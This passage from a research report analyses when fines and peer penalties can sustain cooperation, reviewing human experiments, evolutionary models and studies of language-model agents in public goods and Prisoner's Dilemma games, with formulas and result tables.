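A designer can also write the penalties into the agents' instructions. Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, gave Llama-3-70B-Instruct agents strategies adapted from Boyd and Richerson's model of moralistic punishment. Eight agents in two groups of four repeatedly went out to eat and split the bill, and ordering the expensive meal counted as defection. The prompt told each agent to be a moralist that penalised both defectors and agents that failed to punish, a punisher that penalised only defectors, a cooperator that never punished, or a "reluctant cooperator" that defected until someone punished it.

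After each meal, a formula set the chance that an agent would copy the strategy of another agent picked at random. If the other agent had earned 3 more, for instance, the chance was about 95%.

The researchers ran each combination of two starting mixes and three penalty settings once, for ten rounds. When the fee was 1 and the fine was 3 or 6, only moralists and punishers remained by the end. When the model set both amounts itself, reluctant cooperators took over, possibly because the fines it chose were too small.

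The agents followed their strategies accurately, so this model could apply a punishment rule that someone else had written. Since the prompt specified when to punish, the experiment can't show whether the agents would have chosen to punish on their own. Warnakulasuriya and colleagues call the results preliminary and say that chance affected how strategies spread.

### Rules from a search and rules from a vote

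*Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Phan, 2026) compared two ways of producing such rules. In the automated search, a language model repeatedly rewrote a list of rules and a program tested each version in simulated games. In deliberation, the agents playing the game could propose rules and vote on them every ten rounds, without a debate. A third set of groups had no rules.

All the agents were copies of GPT-OSS-120B. In the public goods game, six agents started with 10 tokens a round, and the pot grew by a factor of 1.5. An agent could spend 1 to 3 tokens on a penalty, and each token removed 3 from the target. After every ten rounds the game eliminated the poorest agent, so only two of the six survived all 40 rounds. The researchers ran each condition ten times and gave every game a stability score:

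$$S = 0.5\,P + 0.3\,V - 0.2\,C,$$

where $P$ is average wealth as a fraction of what full contribution would earn over all 40 rounds, $V$ is the share of agents that survive and $C$ is the share of the token budget that they spend on penalties.

The search produced three rules for this game. Agents should contribute all 10 tokens, announce that they will do so, and spend one token punishing a player who contributed less in the previous round. These rules raised the score to 0.472, compared with 0.376 for rules adopted by vote and 0.336 without rules.

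Niranjani and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to the punishment rule, but the agents hardly used it. If everyone contributed everything and nobody punished, the score would be 0.475 after allowing for the eliminations. The groups came very close to that, so they can't have spent much on penalties. The threat of punishment may have helped, or the agents may simply have obeyed the instruction to contribute 10 tokens. Testing that instruction without the punishment rule would have distinguished these explanations.

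None of the 30 deliberating groups proposed that agents pay to punish one another, but only ten were playing the public goods game, the one game of the three with a specific action for doing so. Niranjani and colleagues attribute the result to a reluctance to sanction fellow members, yet 29 of the 30 groups adopted some kind of penalty. These groups expected the simulation or its overseer to enforce the penalty, for example by automatically deducting tokens from low contributors, but nothing in the program did so. The agents' task was to amend a "constitution", which may have led them to write laws for an authority to enforce. The instructions for the search, by contrast, described the punishment action and included the question of whether its use was "strategic rather than wasteful".

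### Penalties that nobody had written into the rules

Agents without rules spent tokens on penalties, according to the published scores, although the paper's appendix lists $C$ as zero in every public goods game. The clearest evidence comes from games in which the pot didn't grow. Contributing in these games only moves tokens between agents, so without penalties they should have finished with all 1,800 tokens that the game gave them. Groups without rules averaged about 1,570. Each token spent on a penalty destroys 4 in total, so the missing 230 imply about 58 penalty tokens a game. The stability scores, which include a deduction for punishment, lead to the same figure. By this calculation, groups that voted on their rules spent about 11 tokens, and groups with rules from the search spent almost none.

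Agents probably didn't impose these penalties to enforce cooperation. When the pot shrank to 0.75 of what agents put in, groups without rules contributed almost nothing but still spent about 72 tokens on penalties. The eliminations gave agents another reason to penalise, because spending 1 token to take 3 from a rival could save an agent from being the poorest at the next elimination.

Rules from the search were also harmful in this version of the game because they still told agents to contribute everything and punish anyone who didn't.

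| Pot multiplied by | No rules | Rules from a vote | Rules from the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.332 | 0.380 | 0.470 |
| 1 | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 |
| 0.75 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 |

(These scores come from a further set of ten runs per condition, so the first row differs slightly from the earlier results.)

At a multiplier of 0.75, an agent in a fully contributing group gets 7.5 tokens a round, but would have had 10 if everyone had kept their tokens. The search's rules went from producing the best score to producing the worst. The table understates the damage because $P$ compares wealth with what full contribution would earn, so the agents' score stayed about the same even though their earnings halved when the multiplier fell from 1.5 to 0.75. Agents that voted on rules could respond to the new conditions, while those with fixed rules kept contributing at a loss, much as Boyd and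 Richerson's moralists can enforce a wasteful norm.

### When a manager imposes the fines

If one agent has the job of punishing, the group doesn't have to settle which peer should pay for it. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tests this arrangement with a manager who could spend up to 10 tokens a round on fines, with each token removing 3 from a worker, and could also hand out rewards. Groups of five played 20 rounds, with five runs per setting. The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3, Grok 3 and Qwen Plus.

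Grok agents contributed something in 16% of their choices without a manager and in 100% with one. Seyedin and colleagues credit the manager's power to punish, but the groups with managers could also exchange messages, and in another part of the study messages alone raised Grok's cooperation from 4.5% to 95%. Groups that mixed different models provide better evidence, because they could talk with or without a manager. Removing the manager lowered cooperation by 9 to 19.5 percentage points in every mix that included Qwen, the least cooperative model, but barely changed it in the one mix without Qwen.

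### Why the results differ

The four experiments with peer penalties used different models as well as different games, so it's hard to tell which of the two caused a difference in their results. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues let free-riders leave for a group without fines, while Niranjani and colleagues gave agents a reason to make their rivals poorer. Teo's game had neither feature. A model that rewarded others in Guzman Piedrahita's game might well have fined them in Niranjani's.

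The wording of the prompt can matter as much as the penalty itself. Teo described the same fee and fine in four ways and found no consistent pattern in how the labels affected contributions, but some of the differences were large:

| Final contribution | No penalties | "Deduction" | "Fee" | "Points" | "Punishment" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 12.99 | 10.79 | 9.78 | 9.34 | 11.08 |
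| 7 billion parameters | 15.56 | 13.59 | 16.03 | 13.07 | 12.57 |
| 14 billion parameters | 12.47 | 10.29 | 7.73 | 5.92 | 10.70 |
| 32 billion parameters | 8.01 | 7.50 | 5.49 | 5.87 | 7.98 |

The prompts behind the earlier results called the penalty a "deduction". If they had called it a "fee", penalties would have appeared to raise contributions slightly at 7 billion parameters. At 14 billion, penalties lowered contributions three times as much when the prompt used "points" as when it used "deduction". The story around the game can also affect behaviour. When Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues presented their game as a community project, o1-mini's free-riding fell from 69% to 46%, though only in a single run.

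It is also risky to read much into a handful of runs. Seyedin and colleagues twice tested groups of Gemini agents with no manager and no messages, and the agents contributed in 96% of their choices in one experiment but 55.5% in the other. Extending these results to newer models would be riskier still, since even within the Qwen 2.5 family the 14-billion-parameter model penalised high contributors more and the 32-billion-parameter model penalised them less.

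## What must agents be able to do for penalties to work?

A fine deters defection only if defectors lose more to fines than cooperators do. Suppose a defector pays the fine $f$ with probability $d$, and a cooperator pays it with probability $a$. An agent that expects its partner to cooperate does at least as well by cooperating too when

$$f(d-a) \geq T-R.$$

Under a standing rule with perfect information, $d$ is 1 and $a$ is 0. In practice, both depend on what agents can see, whom they choose to penalise and whether fear stops them, while $f$ depends on whether the target actually has to pay. With a fine of 1 in the example Prisoner's Dilemma, $d$ has to exceed $a$ by at least 0.5. A group that fined 60% of defectors and 20% of cooperators would fall short, with a difference of only 0.4, even though it fined defectors at three times the rate.

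### Seeing who did what

Suppose agents follow the standing rule but misread each action with probability $e$. A cooperator then pays by mistake with probability $e$, and a defector escapes with the same probability, so the condition becomes

$$f(1-2e) \geq T-R.$$

The table shows what this means for two cooperators in the example Prisoner's Dilemma, with a fee of 0.3 for each fine.

| Chance of misreading an action | Smallest fine that deters | Loss per round to mistaken fines | Payoff after fines and fees |
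|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.625 | 0.06 | 0.91 |
| 20% | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.77 |
| 30% | 1.25 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| 40% | 2.5 | 1.00 | −0.12 |

A bigger fine makes up for the errors, but cooperators also pay it when they are fined by mistake. At an error rate of 40%, mistaken fines cost each cooperator 1 per round, which is the whole gain from cooperating. Once we add the fees, the players would be better off if they both defected and nobody penalised. At 50%, an observation carries no information about what the other player did, so no fine can sustain cooperation.

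A group can also reduce the errors themselves. If three members watch independently and fine someone only when at least two of them saw a defection, an error rate of 10% falls to 2.8%, and a fine of 0.53 is enough. With an error rate of 40%, this helps much less, because the majority is still wrong 35% of the time. Using three observers doesn't help if they all rely on the same faulty record.

Ambrus and Greiner (2011) tested a faulty record of this kind in *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment*. They put 339 students into groups of three for 50 rounds. In each round, a student either kept 20 tokens or contributed all of them, and each contribution gave every group member 10 tokens. In half of the treatments, the group's record listed 10% of contributions as nothing, but it never listed a free-rider as a contributor. Each token spent on a penalty took 3 tokens from the target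 in the regular version and 6 in the strong one.

| | Contribution, accurate record | Contribution, faulty record | Earnings, accurate record | Earnings, faulty record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalties | 5.6 | 4.0 | 22.8 | 22.0 |
| Regular penalties | 12.4 | 9.6 | 23.7 | 19.1 |
| Strong penalties | 17.6 | 16.0 | 25.5 | 23.5 |

In theory, a slightly larger fine should overcome an error like this. Keeping the tokens gains a player 10, so the total fine needed for deterrence rises only from 10 to 10/0.9, or about 11.1. But people with the faulty record kept penalising one another throughout the game. With regular penalties, the extra contributions were worth about 2.8 tokens per player per round, while fines and fees took about 5.8. With strong penalties, the extra contributions were worth 6.0, and fines and fees took about 4.6.

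The evidence that regular penalties made people poorer is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. A regression shows a significant loss, but a direct comparison of group averages doesn't (p = 0.32). The advantage of strong over regular penalties under the faulty record is better supported (p = 0.03).

Contributors were also less likely to contribute again after a penalty, even when the record had been wrong about them, though they reacted less strongly in that case. With an accurate record, the groups that started and finished with everyone contributing never used a penalty. No group with the faulty record and regular penalties both started and finished with everyone contributing.

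Players may be unable to identify a free-rider even with perfect information about actions. If players begin with different amounts, a contribution of 5 tokens could come from a stingy player with 20 or a generous one with 5. Ambrus and Greiner point to two other experiments in which players saw contributions perfectly but were unsure what others could afford, and penalties were less beneficial there too.

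Designers of learning experiments often remove the problem of identifying offenders. In the games that Vinitsky and colleagues used, agents changed colour according to their recent behaviour, so an agent could recognise an offender without having witnessed the offence. Agents that trade or share computing resources may show no such sign of their behaviour, or may be able to hide it.

### Penalising the harmful action

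Accurate observation doesn't help if agents use it to fine cooperators. Such antisocial penalties raise $a$ just as mistakes do, and they can be harder to eliminate because they are deliberate. This report has already described learners that fined cooperators for profit and language models that penalised high contributors. People also penalise cooperators, even when they collect nothing for doing so.

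Some penalties against contributors are revenge for earlier penalties, but not all. In the first round of Ambrus and Greiner's experiment, contributors received some penalties even though nobody had anything to avenge. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) studied antisocial penalties in a range of societies and, as Ambrus and Greiner note, found that contributors who received them then contributed less. Rand and Nowak (2011) review this and similar research in *The Evolution of Antisocial Punishment in Optional Public Goods Games*. They write that people in Western countries rarely penalise cooperators except in retaliation, but that experiments across cultures have found substantial amounts of antisocial punishment that retaliation can't explain.

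Most evolutionary models assume that only cooperators punish and only defectors are punished. Rand and Nowak removed that restriction from the optional public goods game that Hauert and colleagues had used to explain how punishers could spread when they start out rare. Agents can contribute, defect or stay out for a safe income. They can then pay to punish contributors, defectors, non-participants or any combination. Three moves and eight punishment choices, including punishing no one, give 24 strategies, compared with four in the restricted model.

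They calculated how often a population would cooperate in the long run, averaged over 100,000 random choices of payoffs:

| Who can punish whom | Average cooperation |
|---|---|
| Nobody can punish | 34% |
| Cooperators can punish defectors | 87% |
| Anyone can punish anyone | 34% |

Without punishment, the population cycles. Defectors replace cooperators, non-participants replace defectors, and cooperators then replace non-participants. In the restricted model, punishment can stop this cycle only by helping cooperators resist defectors. With all 24 strategies, punishment can also help non-participants resist cooperators and defectors resist non-participants, so it protects whichever type is already common. Across the random payoffs, agents punished cooperators about as often (40%) as defectors (41%).

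Larger fines don't solve this problem, because they help every type defend its position, including the types that don't cooperate. In the cases where agents cooperated more than 65% of the time, the average fine was 0.11, compared with 7.45 across all cases, and contributions were usually multiplied by a large factor.

An obvious objection to Rand and Nowak's model is that most of the antisocial punishment comes from agents that have left the project but can still reach the people in it. This is like a hermit who avoids the village's shared field but comes back to attack the farmers. García and Traulsen showed in 2012 that selection favours cooperation again if non-participants can't punish cooperators, even if defectors still can. The option to stay out also matters, because when Rand and Nowak made participation compulsory, defectors that punished cooperators were always the most common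 type.

Rand and Nowak also looked for the same pattern in online volunteers. Those who stayed out of an optional game contributed less in a compulsory one, and in a second experiment such people penalised high contributors more. This fits the model, but Rand and Nowak acknowledge that other explanations could fit too. People who distrust groups might both stay out and resent those who contribute.

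Requiring several agents to agree on a penalty may help protect cooperators from being punished. In *Democratic Punishment in Public Good Games with Perfect and Imperfect Observability*, Ambrus and Greiner (2015) let groups decide by majority vote whether to penalise a member. Compared with individual penalties, voting increased cooperation and earnings whether or not information about contributions was accurate, mainly because it reduced antisocial penalties. However, a majority can protect cooperators only if most members want to. In *Evolution of coordinated punishment to enforce cooperation from an unbiased strategy space*, García and Traulsen (2019) modelled every possible strategy and found that agents can also coordinate to punish cooperators, which can undermine cooperation.

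### Penalising without reprisal

An agent that fears a counter-penalty has to add it to the fee. Suppose the target strikes back with probability $\rho$ and takes the same fine $f$ from the penaliser. In the repeated game described earlier, a victim was willing to pay the fee if the discount factor was at least $c/(R-P+c)$. Now the expected cost of penalising is $c + \rho f$, and the condition becomes

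$$\gamma \geq \frac{c+\rho f}{R-P+c+\rho f}.$$

With a fee of 0.3 and a fine of 1, the patience threshold is 0.23 if the target never retaliates and 0.57 if it always does. If the target retaliates 20% of the time, the threshold is 0.33, the same as for defecting forever after a defection. At higher rates of retaliation, penalties require more patience than doing without them.

A selfish target gains nothing from a counter-penalty in a single encounter, because it pays a fee too. But if one counter-penalty persuades others to stop penalizing it, a free-rider can spend 0.3 to avoid several fines of 1. The prospect of future benefits can therefore make counter-penalties credible, just as it does penalties.

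Nikiforakis (2008), in *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games*, gave people a chance to penalise those who had penalised them. Cooperators became less willing to penalise free-riders, cooperation broke down, and groups earned less than groups without penalties. An earlier version, Nikiforakis (2004), in *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games*, reports that cooperation declined both in groups that stayed together and in groups whose members changed every round. Counter-penalties did damage because people wasted money on feuds and because the fear of a feud protected free-riders, possibly without their having to retaliate.

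The long games described earlier don't necessarily solve this problem. *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment* (Bone, Wallace and colleagues, 2015) cites work by Engelmann and Nikiforakis in which penalties lowered earnings, even over many rounds, when people could retaliate.

Experimenters usually prevent reprisals by hiding who imposed a penalty. Ambrus and Greiner, for instance, showed the other members of a group anonymously and in a new random order each round. But hiding the penaliser's identity makes other parts of the mechanism harder to use, because moralistic punishers need to know who failed to punish, and an agent can't earn a good reputation from a penalty nobody can trace to it. A public record of who penalised whom, like the one in Vinitsky and colleagues' design, would support both but would also let every target see whom to retaliate against.

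### Having enough power

Someone must be able to fine each agent, including the most powerful one, enough to make defection unprofitable. Suppose that in the Prisoner's Dilemma, A can fine B 1 but B can fine A only 0.2, and both penalise every defection. A earns 1.3 by defecting on a cooperator, compared with 1 for cooperating. When A defects, B loses 0.5 by cooperating and would lose 1 by defecting, before counting its fee of 0.3 for penalising A. A therefore defects, while the penalties keep B cooperating.

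In a larger group, weak members can combine their fines. A free-rider in the four-player public goods game gains 12 tokens, so three weak members who can each take only 4 tokens from a strong free-rider can together remove the whole gain. This may be why unequal power did so little harm in *Asymmetric Enforcement of Cooperation in a Social Dilemma* (Nikiforakis, Normann and Wallace, 2010), a public goods experiment in which some players could do more damage per token than others. Groups with unequal power cooperated and earned as much as groups with equal power, provided the average damage per token was the same. Stronger players contributed about as much as weaker ones, penalised more and earned more.

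These players couldn't find out who had penalised them, so they couldn't retaliate against a particular person. Bone and colleagues tested unequal power in pairs, where players always knew who had penalised them. Their 120 participants played 50-round Prisoner's Dilemma games in which defecting earned a player 2 more than cooperating, whatever the partner did. After seeing each other's moves, either player could pay 1 to penalise the other. A weak player's penalty removed 1 and a strong player's removed 4, so only strong players could make defection unprofitable. Everyone played one game with a partner of the same strength and one with a partner of different strength.

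| Share of rounds in which the player cooperated | Weak partner | Strong partner |
|---|---|---|
| Weak player | 70% | 77% |
| Strong player | 78% | 84% |

Both types cooperated more with a strong partner, as we'd expect if the threat of a large fine deterred them from defecting. Actual penalties did not seem to increase cooperation. The next table shows how often players who had defected against a cooperator switched to cooperating in the following round.

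| Player who had defected | Not penalised | Penalised |
|---|---|---|
| Weak player, any partner | 43% | 35% |
| Strong player, weak partner | 59% | 61% |
| Strong player, strong partner | 71% | 22% |

Players also retaliated against strong partners who had penalised them, at 21% to 24% of opportunities, even though those partners were now cooperating. No player retaliated against a weak partner. Bone and colleagues suggest that people may see a penalty of 4 for a fee of 1 as an attempt to get ahead, because it leaves the penaliser better off relative to the target.

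The paper's conclusion that penalties did not promote cooperation under any circumstances goes further than the experiment can establish. Every pair could use penalties, so we can't tell from the experiment how much people would have cooperated without them. People may also have saved their penalties for partners who kept defecting and were unlikely to change anyway. The analysis accounted for differences between players, but not for how often each had defected recently. The results are still a serious warning against relying on a penalty to change the behaviour of someone the threat has already failed to deter.

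One possible explanation was that players could only cooperate fully or not at all, so a penalised player who was about to return to cooperation couldn't do more. Bone, Wallace and colleagues (2016), in *Power Asymmetries and Punishment in a Prisoner’s Dilemma with Variable Cooperative Investment*, repeated the experiment with six levels of cooperation and raised the fine strong players could impose to 6. Again, people chose higher levels of cooperation with strong partners, but a penalty from a strong partner didn't make them increase their level in the next round.

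The most extreme way to concentrate the power to penalise is to give it all to one member. In *Monopolizing sanctioning power under noise eliminates perverse punishment* (Fischer et al., 2016), this stopped misdirected penalties when information was unreliable, but it didn't increase cooperation. Concentrating power can reduce $a$ by taking it away from people who misuse it, but $d$ then depends on whether a single member is willing and able to penalise every defector.

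### Keeping the target from leaving

A fine has no effect on an agent that can walk away before paying it. Suppose that after defecting, an agent can either pay the fine and return to mutual cooperation, or refuse and earn $o$ per round somewhere else. Paying is worthwhile only if

$$f \leq \frac{\gamma(R-o)}{1-\gamma}.$$

The fine must also be at least $T-R$ to deter defection in the first place. A fine that satisfies both conditions exists only if

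$$\gamma \geq \frac{T-R}{T-o}.$$

If the agent can expect only the mutual-defection payoff elsewhere ($o = P = 0$), the threshold in the example game is 0.33, the same as when the threat of permanent defection sustains cooperation without penalties. A fine that the target can refuse can therefore deter only what the threat of ending the relationship would already deter. It can still be useful because it lets the players resume cooperation after a mistake.

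Better alternatives make refusal more attractive. If the agent can quickly find new partners and earn 0.8 per round with them, the threshold rises to 0.71. In a large market where nobody checks an agent's history, the agent might lose almost nothing by refusing, and then hardly any fine would be enforceable.

Bone and colleagues let players sit out any round, partly so that strong players couldn't force weak ones to accept exploitation. Sitting out also prevented any penalty in that round. Weak players sat out 19% of the time with strong partners and 12% with weak ones. Players were more likely to sit out after receiving a penalty, so some apparently avoided further penalties by withdrawing instead of cooperating. Bone and colleagues suggest that penalties might work better without this option, but didn't test it. The language-model agents that free-rode in a group without sanctions also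 avoided penalties without cooperating.

This is consistent with Hauert and colleagues' results, even though punishers in their model spread only if agents are free to stay out. Agents in that model decide whether to take part before anyone contributes, and those that take part and defect can't leave before punishers penalize them. A group can therefore let agents decline to join and still hold its members to the rules they accepted.

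### Making the target mind

So far, the fine has always mattered to the agent that received it. In experiments with people, experimenters ensure this by subtracting fines from money that people want to take home. Even then, the amount a penalty can take is limited. Bone and colleagues gave each player 75 units at the start of a game to cover losses, and the three players who ran out had to stop. Ambrus and Greiner's regular penalties could never remove more than the target had earned from the public goods game in that round.

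In learning experiments, researchers usually subtract the fine directly from the target's reward, as Tang and colleagues did, so the target can't dispute or ignore it. This makes the strong assumption that a peer can reduce another agent's reward at will. Yet Tang and colleagues say that their method doesn't rely on assumptions about the environment, and they criticise earlier methods as unrealistic for rewarding agents who penalise others.

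The assumption that a fine will stay in each agent's reward function is hardest to defend when the agents have different owners. Vinitsky and colleagues point out that designers may want to change their agents' reward functions without affecting everyone else. An owner who can do that can also delete the fine. In the example Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent trained without the fine would earn its owner 1.5 against a cooperator instead of 1. A fine that exists only as a number in the training program would never reduce the owner's actual income, so for the fine to work, it must take away something the owner values.

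The most direct solution is for each owner to deposit money with a third party before the agents interact. The third party would take fines from the deposit, so the target could not refuse to pay. The deposit must be large enough to cover the fines, including mistaken ones. With a 10% error rate and a fine of 0.625, even an agent that always cooperates would lose about 6 over 100 rounds.

The third party also has to decide which fines to collect. If it accepts every request, agents can use it to fine cooperators. If it checks each accusation, it needs reliable evidence of what happened, and it becomes a central authority with most of the power to punish that the peers once had. Agents that can't agree on a central punisher might find it just as hard to agree on who should hold the deposits.

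Other penalties take effect without the target's consent or a shared account. An agent can stop trading with a defector, exclude it from a shared resource or warn others about it. Vinitsky and colleagues give the examples of a one-star restaurant review and a database of sanctions that self-driving cars could read. Such records only hurt an offender if many other agents read them, believe them and refuse to deal with it. An agent's owner may also escape the penalty altogether by relaunching the agent under a new name.

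Signals of disapproval are weaker still. Vinitsky and colleagues note that drivers dislike being honked at mostly because they understand what it means, and may feel guilty or angry. A honk gives a self-driving car no incentive to change its behaviour unless its designers have built one in. Their model also assumes that every agent knows which events count as penalties, but real drivers may also honk to warn of danger. If the car treats warnings as penalties, it could learn to avoid good driving that happened near a hazard.
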